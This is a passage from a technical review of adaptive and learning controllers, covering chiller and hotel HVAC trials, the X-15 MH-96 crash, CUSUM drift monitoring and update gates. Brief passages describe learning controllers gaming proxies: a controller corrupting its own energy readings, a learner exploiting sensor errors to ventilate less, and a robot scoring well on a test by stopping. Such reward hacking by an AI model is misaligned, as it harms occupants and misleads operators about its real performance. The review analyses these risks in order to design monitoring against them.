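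Xu and colleagues' protective system places two neural networks in front of the controller. One predicts the current temperature from the previous 20 readings and actions, and the other selects either the prediction or the sensor's reading. The system greatly reduced violations, though in the four-zone building it raised the energy cost to as much as 23% above the fault-free level. It was less reliable when faults lasted for several readings in a row, reducing violations in a single-zone building by between 12.5% and 89%.

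A random jump to 40°C is also much easier to recognise than a steady two-degree error. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that biased and drifting sensors account for more than a quarter of faults in the units that regulate airflow to rooms. Earlier studies they review deal with fixed errors, including one on a biased condenser-water sensor in a chiller plant, but often by assuming that engineers have an accurate model of the building.

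The hotel's temperature forecaster, which learns from every reading, recovered from brief faults in a replay of the hotel's data. Ali and colleagues report that its errors settled within one, five and nine readings after three isolated jumps of 3 to 5°C. If a fault shifted the readings permanently, the forecaster would learn the offset, and its error would then no longer reveal the fault.

### Redundant sensors and energy balances

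When two sensors disagree, operators need more evidence to tell which is wrong, and a third sensor often provides it. In a chiller plant, a technician could switch off the compressors and keep the pumps running until the water throughout the loop is at nearly the same temperature. The thermometer on the return pipe, the one in the chiller and the master sensor should then agree. If one differs from the other two by two degrees, it is probably faulty, unless somebody calibrated the other two against the same bad reference.

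An energy balance can do a similar job while the plant runs. The heat a chiller releases into the condenser water should equal the heat it takes from the chilled water plus the energy used by its compressor. Suppose 1,000 gallons of chilled water a minute return at 55°F, and the compressor uses 250 kW. The chiller releases about 488 tons of heat (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW) if the chilled water leaves at 45°F, and about 404 tons if it leaves at 47°F. With 1,250 gallons of condenser water a minute, the condenser water would warm by 9.4°F or 7.8°F, respectively. The balance can therefore identify the faulty sensor, provided the flow meters and the other thermometers are accurate enough to resolve the 1.6°F difference.

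Such a check loses its value if it keeps adjusting itself to the sensor it is checking. Xu and colleagues use a model that predicts the next room temperature from the last one, the airflow and the weather, then adds the average of its recent errors. The added term makes the predictions more accurate, but it would also absorb a constant sensor error within a few steps. Engineers could avoid this by fitting a balance to readings taken just after calibration and then freezing it. The frozen balance would still show the offset, but it would also raise false alarms as the equipment aged.

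Ali and colleagues plan to keep their verification separate in this way, judging savings against a main energy meter and a model fitted only to days when the old controls ran the building, without any signal from the learning controller. This would expose a controller that gained by corrupting its own energy readings. It would not have exposed a master sensor that read two degrees low in the chiller plant, because sending out water at 47°F would have saved real energy. Only a separate thermometer in the water could have shown that the limit had been broken.

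## Flight records of self-adjusting controllers

Aviation has the longest record of controllers that change their own settings while in use, and that record includes a fatal accident. The three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the X-15-3 had an adaptive autopilot, the Honeywell MH-96. It crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident up to 2014 to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence of safety, because few people had flown with such a system. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, note that the systems NASA had flown were all experimental or prototype.

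### How the MH-96 set its gains

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 climbed under rocket power, sometimes above 350,000 feet, and glided back to land, all in about 12 minutes. Its tail surfaces steered by pushing against the air, so a movement that turned the aircraft sharply at low altitude did almost nothing at the top of the climb, where small rockets took over. The force the tail surfaces could produce depended on dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the aircraft's speed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives a range from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

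The MH-96 found a suitable gain for each flight condition by trial. It passed the pilot's command through a reference model, which gave the rate at which the aircraft should turn. It subtracted the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A gain changer raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of oscillating, then held it there by keeping the oscillation below a preset size.

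Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the gain changer's input as

y = |filtered control signal| − k_set

The filter passes only frequencies at which instability was expected, around half a cycle per second, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when it is negative. Unlike the tank controller described earlier, which drifted towards instability by accident, the MH-96 was designed to operate close to it, because a high gain makes the aircraft follow the reference model closely even if its aerodynamics are poorly known.

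The X-15-3's automatic gain adjustment mostly worked for 65 flights. NASA reports that the aircraft responded almost identically in nearly all conditions where its tail surfaces were effective, and that the system compensated for changes to the airframe. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two X-15s, which lacked the system. The difference was clearest during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

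The size of the oscillation was only an indirect measure of how close the loop was to instability. A pilot's stick movements could produce signals at the same frequencies, which lowered the gain and made control worse at bad moments. In other cases the gain rose too high, and the aircraft's motions grew instead of dying away.

NASA also found that pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, because the backup channels and automatic gain changes compensated. In the 1971 report, NASA reasonably treated this as evidence of reliability, but it also means that a pilot could lose part of the system without knowing. A cooling controller that learned to work around a failing valve could similarly hide the fault from operators.

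### The flight of 15 November 1967

The accident began with an experiment. The X-15-3 carried a probe in its right wingtip pod, driven by an off-the-shelf motor. The probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and nobody had tested it for high-altitude conditions. In thin air the motor's high voltage arced and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

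| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3 |
| 10:31:07 | The probe motor starts arcing at about 90,000 feet |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose starts drifting right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control puts the peak altitude at about 261,000 feet |
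| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends in an inverted 45° dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to drive the tail surfaces back and forth |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and nothing on it showed which one was in use. He had switched it to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. His later corrections were consistent with reading it as if it were in the normal mode, so he was probably misreading it. He was also trying to complete a demanding set of experiments while his controls worked only intermittently.

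Ground controllers had evidence of trouble almost from the start. The telemetry became erratic, its altitude and velocity readings disagreed with the radar, and Adams had reported the warning lights. Fifteen seconds after Adams reported losing the dampers, the flight controller told him he was looking "real good". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions became clear. They found no evidence of spatial disorientation, a popular explanation for the accident, during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

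### What the adaptive controller contributed

The MH-96 did not start this chain of events, but it caused the final oscillation. Adams had come out of the spin when the tail surfaces began swinging to their limits at their maximum speed of 26° per second. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the structural loads from that oscillation and list the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor.

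At the top of the flight, the tail had almost no air to push against, so the gain changer drove the gains to their maximum. Those gains suited the thin air but were far too high for the dive. The spin ended at about 118,000 feet, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, where the air is more than ten times denser. If the speed had stayed the same, the highest safe gain would have fallen by roughly the same factor within 24 seconds.

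Hardware limits could then keep the oscillation going. Engineers can analyse this with a describing function, which replaces a limited component with its average gain for a sine wave of a given size. If a component clips signals at a fixed limit, its average gain is about 0.61 for a wave whose peaks are twice that limit. In a loop whose gain is 1.64 times the critical value, an oscillation therefore grows until its peaks are twice the limit, then continues at that size. At ten times the critical gain, the peaks reach about 13 times the limit. A limit on the control surface's speed is worse than clipping because it also delays the surface's movement. If a gain changer measures the signal after clipping, the measurement no longer shows how far the gain is above its safe value.

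NASA (2015) quotes Jeb Orr, an engineer who worked on the reanalysis, warning that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this oscillation. Describing functions were available in the 1960s, but they are harder to apply to a large neural network than to a loop with one gain per axis, so the warning seems more serious for controllers now trained and tested mainly in simulators.

Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to direct rocket control, but he appears to have forgotten. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Freezing the gains near the peak of the flight would instead have kept them at their maximum during the dive. The MH-96 did have a switch that set the gains to their minimum. Likewise, stopping a plant controller's updates does not replace a fallback that takes over automatically, as the one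 in Luo and colleagues' trials did.

### Simulating the crash with a newer controller

Dydek and colleagues tested whether a controller with a stability proof would have survived. They had no recorded data from the flight, so they worked from an account based on the radio transcript. They built their aircraft model from wind-tunnel, flight and theoretical data. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, starting 80 seconds into the run.

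With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, during which the controller's gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. With the replacement controller, the aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault.

The replacement for the MH-96 adjusts several parameters at once, keeps them within a bound, and corrects its updates for the known limits of the tail surfaces. It uses more measurements than the MH-96 and accounts for how movement about one axis affects another. When one tail surface weakens, a pitch command also rolls the aircraft. The MH-96 could raise or lower its gain on each axis, but no setting of those gains corrects for this coupling.

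The simulation by Dydek and colleagues can't support their claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller. They simulated a lasting loss of effectiveness, a fault that the replacement controller's equations explicitly include. The real disturbance came and went, affected the instruments as well as the controls, and ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic controller, so it left out the misreading of an instrument that was part of the accident.

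It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from adaptation. The replacement adds an adaptive part to a fixed baseline controller tuned at ten points along the planned flight path. The conference paper does not show how the baseline would have performed alone.

The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious, describing how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics "might have led" to the crash. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), a later NASA-backed study, has better evidence on the cause of the accident. It uses reconstructed flight data as well as simulation, and gives much more weight to how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected Adams's decisions.

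### Adding adaptation to a fixed controller

NASA applied lessons from the X-15 to the autopilot of its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. The autopilot starts from a conventional controller with fixed gains. An adaptive part raises the overall gain when the tracking error becomes excessive and lowers it when signals appear at undesirable frequencies. Unlike the X-15's MH-96, it does not need to keep raising the gain towards the edge of instability.

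In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter, using another controller to make the aircraft's pitching motion match the rocket's. The flights covered more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, both normal and extreme. Engineers gained flight experience with the algorithm, although a fighter cannot reproduce everything about the rocket.

NASA accepts that engineers could optimise a fixed controller before flight if they knew the vehicle and its environment exactly. It argues for adaptation as a way to handle the unexpected. A review of reusable launch vehicle data from 1990 to 2002 found that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that resulted from other malfunctions. Advanced guidance, navigation and control covers much more than adaptive control, so the figure is at best an upper limit on what adaptation could have contributed.

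NASA also flew neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. An early network learned the aircraft's aerodynamics before flight and stayed fixed in the air. A later design kept learning in flight and added corrections when the aircraft's motion departed from a reference model. Software limited those corrections. Engineers tested the design by simulating a jammed tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but pilots tended to over-correct in roll and set off oscillations.

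The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research, flew mock air combat in 2022 and 2023 under neural networks that engineers had trained in simulation. Safety pilots on board could take over. The networks did not learn in the air, but the engineers revised the software between flights, which is a form of periodic retraining.

### Tracking a reference and raising a reward

The main dangers in these records are instability and confusion between pilot and controller. The records show almost no exploitation, but the adaptive controllers had little to exploit. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's turning rate with the rate set by a reference model. The best possible result was zero difference, and the system was not rewarded for saving fuel or flying further. If a rate sensor had read 2° per second too high, the aircraft would have turned 2° per second too slowly, and making the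 sensor error larger would not have improved the controller's result.

A chiller controller that minimises energy use has no such stopping point, so the absence of exploitation in flight is weak evidence about a reward-driven learner. The flight record also covers little operating time. The X-15-3's 65 flights with the MH-96, at about 12 minutes each, total about 13 hours of adaptation, while the setpoint in the earlier example of the faulty pipe sensor took about 17 hours to climb by two degrees.

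## Tests of drift monitoring

Ground controllers had warning signs during the X-15-3's last flight and did not act on them. Operators of a cooling plant can also fail to act on warning signs, because a fouled heat exchanger or an ageing thermometer changes the readings only slightly each week. Drift monitoring software compares a plant's data with a reference and raises an alarm when the two differ for too long. How well it works depends on what has drifted and on whether the reference has drifted too.

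### Five kinds of drift

| What drifts | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Scale builds up in a heat exchanger | The plant uses more energy than a fixed model predicts for the same load and weather |
| The sensors | A thermometer loses its calibration | Two instruments disagree, or an energy balance does not close |
| The distribution of inputs | A new tenant fills an empty floor | Readings fall in combinations that were rare in the training data |
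| The learner's parameters | A gain creeps upwards | The policy's actions change on a fixed set of recorded states |
| The gap between proxy and intended outcome | The comfort score holds steady while a room gets hot | A separate measurement of the outcome, such as a survey or a handheld thermometer |

*Development of FDD-ON* (2026) sets out a vocabulary for faults in building air systems. It distinguishes a biased sensor, which is consistently wrong, from a drifting one, whose error grows gradually. It also has a category for software that someone has set up incorrectly. But a continual learner can arrive at a bad setting that nobody chose, so its parameters need a separate check.

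Engineers can test a policy for drift without involving the plant. They save a few hundred recorded states at commissioning, run each new version of the policy on them, and compare its actions with the original ones. A frozen policy always gives the same actions, so any difference means somebody has changed the software. A continual learner's actions will normally differ, so the engineers have to decide how much change is too much.

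Several of these causes can produce the same symptom. If the energy used per unit of cooling rises by 5%, the heat exchangers may be fouled, the flow meter may be reading low, or the learner may have adopted worse settings. With a frozen policy, engineers can at least rule out the last cause.

### The cumulative-sum test

Many monitors apply a statistical test to one reading at a time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would look harmless individually. It first converts each reading to y, its distance from the normal mean in standard deviations, and then updates two running totals:

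high total = max(0, previous high total + y − k)

low total = max(0, previous low total − y − k)

The software raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k returns both totals to zero in normal operation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an upward shift of one standard deviation in the reading adds 0.5 per sample to the high total on average, so the total takes about ten samples to reach 5.

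*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of samples before an alarm for this test and for a simpler one that flags any single reading more than three deviations from the mean:

| Shift in the mean | Cumulative sum | Single reading |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 deviations | 38 | 155 |
| 1 deviation | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 deviations | 4.0 | 6.3 |
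| 3 deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At one sample every five minutes, the cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 52 minutes and gives a false alarm about every 465 samples, or 39 hours. A hundred sensors produce 28,800 samples a day and therefore about 62 false alarms, more than any operator would investigate.

In theory, a higher threshold solves this problem. By a standard approximation, raising h to about 9.1 cuts false alarms to one a day across all 100 sensors, and the test still detects a one-deviation shift in about an hour and a half. A single-reading test with the same false-alarm rate would need limits of 4.1 deviations and would take about four days. The difference grows with the number of channels. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 channels, each tested once a second. Keeping false alerts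 to one every ten days would require limits of about 6.8 deviations, which can make slow faults hard to detect.

All these figures apply when the engineers know the true mean and standard deviation. In practice they estimate both, and in the textbook chapter's simulations the usual estimate of the standard deviation is more than 10% too low about one time in ten. An estimate exactly 10% too low would cause a false alarm about every 195 samples, or nearly 150 a day, instead of every 465 samples.

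The figures also assume that readings are normally distributed and independent from one sample to the next, as Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, states for the software behind the chapter's calculations. Successive room temperatures are far from independent, because a room changes little in five minutes. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the last, and the correlation fades at the same rate over longer gaps, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be with independent readings, and false alarms are much more frequent. Correlation between sensors matters less. Alone, it would leave the average at 62 alarms a day but make them cluster, for example when a cold front affects twenty sensors at once. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) also assumes independence over time in a factory case, where it calculates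 one false alarm per 12.3 hours for a simpler chart. It leaves the correlation in the data unmodelled because the factory wanted simple rules.

The usual remedy is to predict each reading from recent ones and test the prediction errors instead. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) applies this method to data from aluminium smelting. The errors are approximately independent, but the method also removes much of the fault's effect from the data being tested. Suppose the correlation between successive readings is 0.9 and a thermometer suddenly starts reading one standard deviation too high. The first prediction error contains the whole jump, but later predictions are based on readings that are also too high, so each later error contains only a tenth of the jump. The test then needs roughly 150 samples, or half a day, to detect the fault,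 instead of ten samples.

### Why feedback hides a faulty sensor

A control loop can hide a fault even from a well-designed test. Let a sensor read b degrees too high, so that

reading = true temperature + b

The controller adjusts the cooling until the reading equals the setpoint. At that point

true temperature = setpoint − b

The sensor reading stays at the setpoint, but the actual temperature of the room or water is off by the full sensor error. If the fault grows slowly, the controller corrects the reading as fast as the fault develops, so a chart of the reading never shows anything unusual.

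A sudden fault is visible only briefly because the control loop corrects for it. Suppose a sensor whose readings normally have a standard deviation of 0.5°F starts to read 1°F too high, and the loop removes half of the remaining error every five minutes. The deviations at successive samples are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 standard deviations. Ignoring noise, the cumulative sum is 1.5, 2, 2 and 1.75 before falling back to zero. Without the loop's correction, it would have passed the alarm threshold of 5 after about four samples.

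The fault still shows in the valve's position, because the loop now has to open the valve further to keep the reading on target. But the position also depends on the weather and the load, so a monitor needs a model of both to detect that the valve is too far open. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) studies this in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. When a fault is masked, the controllers may hold the variables near their setpoints, but the relation between the plant's inputs and outputs changes substantially. An outside thermal disturbance also makes the cooling loop move its valve, although nothing in the plant has changed, so an alarm on valve position alone could not distinguish the disturbance from a fault. The paper's method deliberately disturbs a purge valve's control loop and measures how the plant responds.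 Adaptive control similarly needs persistent excitation to identify its parameters.

Sensor drift occurred in the chiller trials with Trane. A chart of a chiller's own thermometer readings would look normal even as the thermometer drifted, because the chiller holds that reading at its setpoint. The drift is visible in the plots described earlier, in which Luo and colleagues compared the chiller thermometers with the master sensor. One of those plots has a jump where technicians recalibrated the chiller thermometers.

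So the biggest sudden change in that plot was the repair. A detector tuned to sudden jumps could miss months of drift and then raise an alarm when a technician fixed the sensor. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger has a similar effect because the exchanger's efficiency recovers at once. The software changes that engineers made during the trials could also look like changes in the plant. A monitor therefore needs the maintenance log as well as the sensor data.

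Running a cumulative sum on the difference between the two thermometers would avoid the masking. If that difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.5°F, a 2°F error is four standard deviations, and the test would detect it in about two samples. But the comparison is valid only when one chiller runs alone, which may not happen for weeks in hot weather. The learning controller also added a feedback loop, because its 47°F setpoint brought the master reading back up to the limit, where it looked normal.

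### Fixed and learning references

If one of the two thermometers drifts by 0.01°F a day, a monitor whose fixed reference was set when both were accurate will measure an error of half a standard deviation after 25 days. By then it raises an alarm about every three hours instead of every 39 hours. After 50 days it raises one about every hour.

If the software recalculates the normal mean every night from the previous day's data, each day's readings differ from that mean by only 0.01°F on average, so the alarm rate hardly changes. After 200 days the thermometer is off by 2°F, and the monitor has not detected the drift.

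A continual learner can absorb a slow fault in the same way. In a replay of eighteen months of data, Ali and colleagues' hotel forecaster needed no separate retraining, and its daily error showed no upward trend over the final 25 days. This is good evidence that the forecaster keeps up with the thermometer readings, but not that the thermometers stayed accurate, because the forecaster is scored on the same readings it learns from. Ali and colleagues list drift monitoring among their plans for the system.

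With a frozen policy, the rule linking readings to actions is a fixed reference. If the same readings lead to the same valve positions but energy use rises, the cause must lie outside the policy. With a continual learner, both the plant and the policy may have changed. Better control can offset the extra energy that a fouled heat exchanger needs, keeping energy use level while the equipment deteriorates.

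Learning can also make a fault easier to find if a model parameter has a physical meaning. For example, if one parameter represents the offset between two thermometers, an engineer can see the drift in its value. The hotel forecaster has about 14,000 parameters for each group of equipment, and none is likely to correspond to a single sensor's error.

An operator can also get a fixed reference by running a frozen monitor, like the frozen energy balance described earlier, beside a policy that keeps learning. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) proposes this use for a model that responds to the weather and control commands but not to changes in the real equipment, so it provides a benchmark of how healthy equipment would behave. Somebody has to decide when to update such a monitor as the plant ages, and the monitor needs good data at the start. Xu and colleagues trained their temperature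 predictor on eight days of operation and suggest that engineers can assume a new building's sensors are free of faults for that long. If a technician installed one of the sensors badly, the predictor would learn its error as part of normal operation.

### A baseline from days under conventional control

Nobody can measure how much energy a building would have used under its old controls while the new ones are running. Engineers estimate it with a counterfactual baseline, a model that predicts energy use from the weather and similar factors. If they fitted this model to all the data, it would gradually learn the new controller's habits and stop showing their effect. Ali and colleagues avoid this, as mentioned earlier, by fitting theirs only to days under conventional control. The saving on a given day is then

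saving = predicted energy under conventional control − metered energy

The model is for the second of the two hotels, which has 545 rooms and a main meter that records cooling energy daily. It is a simple regression in which energy use rises with the day's average temperature above a balance point of 20.25°C and also depends on humidity. Engineers can interpret its coefficients, and it performed at least as well as more complex models.

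In a check on 46 days that the model had not seen, again under conventional control, its predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered one. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because its error on a single day was at least 8.6% and errors on neighbouring days tend to go in the same direction. With the correlation of 0.7 that Ali and colleagues assume in their planning, a 46-day total would typically be off by about 3% by chance. The check shows no sign of a large bias but cannot establish that the model is accurate to a tenth of a percent.

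On a different 43-day period, the model's bias was 7.85%, above its 5% limit. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a change in the hotel, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier, relative to outdoor heat and humidity. An error of that size could hide a real 5% saving or make one appear where there was none. Such a change in a plant would also make an operator want a learning controller.

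Refitting the baseline can make it more accurate. When Ali and colleagues extended its training data to 607 days under conventional control, the error in the total for one test period fell from 6.05% to 1.38%. Refitting only on data from conventional control lets the baseline follow changes in the building while keeping out most of the learner's influence. However, if the learner runs every day, there is no new data for refitting. The operator would have to return to conventional control from time to time and give up any savings from the learner on those days. Their planned trial would do this by alternating the two controllers daily.

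Confirming a saving against the baseline is also slow. Ali and colleagues calculate that it would take about four weeks for a 10% saving and about four months for a 5% saving. The uncertainty would still be half the size of the saving, at 68% confidence.

### Measured detection rates and delays

Studies of detectors measure success in different ways. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) measures the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm, which a repair team would want to know. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) reports the percentage of faulty samples that the detector flags. Its tests on the Tennessee Eastman process each contain 800 faulty samples, taken three minutes apart. A detector that missed the first 80 and flagged all the rest would score 90%, even though its first alarm came four hours late.

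Monitors can detect a fault quickly when it soon affects a measured variable. In *OperAItor* (2026), a study of fault-tolerant operation in a chemical process, the monitor confirmed a gradually failing hydrogen pressure valve after 8.5 minutes, once the valve's reduced capacity had caused a large enough pressure deviation. Finding the cause was harder. In 20 other scenarios, all three diagnostic methods placed at least one true fault among their top three suspects, but the top suspect was sometimes wrong. Some faults, including blocked vents and biased pressure readings, had similar early symptoms. An operator who mistakes a biased sensor for a blocked vent may repair the wrong part and leave the controller learning from the sensor's biased readings.

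Detection rates measured in simulators have not carried over well to real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The disturbances imitated an attacker and included slow sensor drift with occasional missing readings. Blakely set a false-positive budget of 0.1%, or about two false alarms a week for a detector that checks a plant every five minutes. When disturbances stayed within the sensors' permitted ranges, the classical statistical detectors reached a 100% detection rate on six of the seven simulated types. Rates were lower on the real records, where neural networks did worst. The detectors ranked similarly on both, so a simulator may help an engineer choose a detector but not predict how often it will work.

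Those disturbances were designed to be hard to notice, but ordinary faults seem to show the same gap. Blakely cites a benchmark by Hartung and co-authors in which thirty methods scored far lower on two pilot plants than published results for the Tennessee Eastman simulation suggest. Even Blakely's real-plant test may be too easy, because it added the disturbances to recordings of normal operation, where no controller could react to the false readings and mask them through feedback.

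Monitoring may not need to detect every fault if some do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days with a fixed rule that boosted ventilation when a carbon dioxide sensor read 1,000 parts per million or more. With eight times the normal sensor drift, 7% of the rule's decisions differed from those it would have made with perfect information, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

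Drift could do only limited harm in this simulation, though, because carbon dioxide was above the threshold 41% of the time with perfect information and 48% with no boost. The drift was also random, so some zones got too much air and others too little, and these errors partly cancelled in the averages. If a learner saved energy by ventilating less, its updates would favour errors that reduced ventilation, and the errors would cancel much less.

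### Alarms and the speed of learning

An alarm does not undo what the controller did before it sounded, which matters more the faster the controller can change. In the earlier example of the faulty pipe sensor, the setpoint rose by 0.01°F per update. A test that detected the fault in ten samples would raise an alarm after the setpoint had moved only 0.1°F, early enough to prevent nearly all of the two-degree climb if somebody responds. The energy baseline would need weeks to reveal the fault, but the climb takes 17 hours. In the hotel, the safety envelope allows a fully open valve to shut in about ten samples, so the room could lose its cooling before the ten-sample test raised an alarm.

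A person or an automated system must also respond correctly. Stopping updates does not remove any exploit the policy has already learned, and going back to an older version helps only if that version predates the fault. Switching to the fallback controller stops the learned behaviour, but the fallback may rely on the same faulty sensor.

Changing the alarm settings cannot reveal a problem in an outcome that nobody measures. The hotel's larger air-handling units forecast and record the temperature of the return air, which is a mixture from all the spaces a unit serves. If one space is too hot and another too cold, the mixture's temperature can stay normal indefinitely and pass every test. A technician with a thermometer could find the problem, but checking five of 100 rooms at random each month would take 20 months on average to reach the one that is too hot, unless a guest complained first.

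## Tests of update gating

An update gate tests each new policy before it can control the plant, whereas drift monitoring can reveal a bad policy only after it has started running the plant. Some designs have no gate. In the MathWorks arrangement described earlier, the controller board starts using new parameters from the desktop computer with no test in between.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a policy in stages. Engineers first evaluate it offline, stress it in a simulator and replay recorded events through a digital twin, a simulation of the particular system. The policy then runs in shadow mode before controlling a small part of the system (a canary deployment). Engineers deploy it fully only after testing monitoring and rollback. Before any of these tests, a policy that learns from its own plant also needs its data screened and a limit on how far training may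 move it from the policy in service.

### Gates and safety envelopes

A safety envelope limits the actions of whichever policy the gate allows to run, so it still applies when a bad policy passes the gate. In the hotel, the limit of ten percentage points per step is measured from the last executed command, whether that came from the learned controller or the old one. In the chiller plant, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

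An envelope can also be too tight. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers had never needed to write down their constraints so exactly. Some combinations of constraints ruled out every action, so the plant went back to its fallback controller. Some limits on readings were so strict that the conventional program broke them too.

Simulated robot arms provide a more extreme case. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) screened every action against four rules, which cut violations by 98–100% on five of six tasks. But one rule, a keep-out zone across the middle of the workspace, discarded the robot's entire action on 75–100% of steps, and the robots completed none of the tasks. The test counted only violations, so stopping the robot earned a nearly perfect score. An envelope that stopped a cooling plant would also score well on this kind of test,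 even as the rooms heated up.

Some safety layers are learned. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained a network to assign a penalty to each action in a simulated polymer reactor. While the reactor runs, software nudges the policy's action towards a lower penalty. This helped keep the simulated reactor stable. However, if the network were trained on a faulty sensor's data, the software could nudge actions the wrong way, whereas the hotel's ten-point rule has no parameters that bad data could change.

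### A night's training in the hotel

Ali and colleagues put five gates between a raw reading and the hotel's temperature forecaster:

- A missing-reading gate handles gaps in the data.
- A range gate clips temperatures to physically plausible values.
- A numerical gate replaces infinite or undefined values with zero.
- A learning gate skips any update with an undefined error or gradient, and caps the gradient's size.
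- A lifecycle gate prevents overlapping updates and half-written files, and refuses to start a network that does not match its saved parameters.

These gates screen data and updates, but nothing tests the updated forecaster before its next prediction. The valve controller learns more slowly and through a different process. Software records each executed command and what followed it. If it recorded proposed commands instead, the learner would attribute the plant's response to the wrong command whenever the envelope had clipped the proposal.

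Each night the learner trains on a mixture of the latest day's records and older ones. Its training objective includes an anchor, a penalty of

β · ((new action − deployed policy's action) / 0.10)²

where an action is a fraction of full valve opening and β sets the weight. A ten-point difference costs β, but a one-point difference costs only a hundredth of that, so the anchor discourages large moves much more than small ones. In a sixty-day replay, a controller built to the original specification drifted 49 to 90 points from the incumbent.

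Software then scores the candidate on the held-out Sundays, using four measures:

- How far its valve positions are from those of the old control system, and how often it holds a valve at an extreme.
- How closely its predicted returns match the returns in the records. If the average error is above 5, the software disregards the candidate's value estimates.
- An estimate of its total reward from logged data, which Ali and colleagues treat only as a rough indication.
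- How often it moves the valve in the physically right direction when it departs from the incumbent by at least five points.

Promotion replaces the policy file in a single operation, so the controller never loads half of one policy and half of another.

The Sunday test provides less evidence than its size suggests. With 104 units and 288 readings a day, one Sunday supplies about 30,000 records, but they all share one day's weather. Candidates from Monday to Saturday are also tested on the same set of Sundays, so there are several chances for one to pass because it happens to suit those days.

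The learned controller has run only in shadow mode, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on comfort or energy use. Ali and colleagues set criteria in advance for a four-week test of the nightly learner, including a median distance of no more than five points from the original frozen policy. The anchor allows small nightly changes to build up, and measuring distance from a fixed policy guards against this.

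### Model unit tests in the chiller plant

Luo and colleagues needed a different test because their early networks could predict energy use well while ignoring the controller's actions. Such a network cannot help a controller search for the best action.

The team used engineering knowledge to list a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce, and checked them against historical data. For example, at a load of about 200 tons, running two chillers uses more energy than running one, but at 800 tons it uses less. Each unit test took a recorded state, changed one action and compared the predicted effect with the expected one. In one test, the chillers were set to 42°F, and the network had to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved by half a degree either way.

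These tests eventually became too numerous to inspect by hand, so the team combined them:

score = average over relationships of (average |predicted change − expected change| / normal size of the change)

This aggregate score, where lower is better, became the "main deciding factor" in whether to deploy a new model. The team accepted some models with a larger ordinary prediction error because they responded to actions more realistically. The published comparisons are between model designs, so it is unclear whether each day's retrained network also had to pass.

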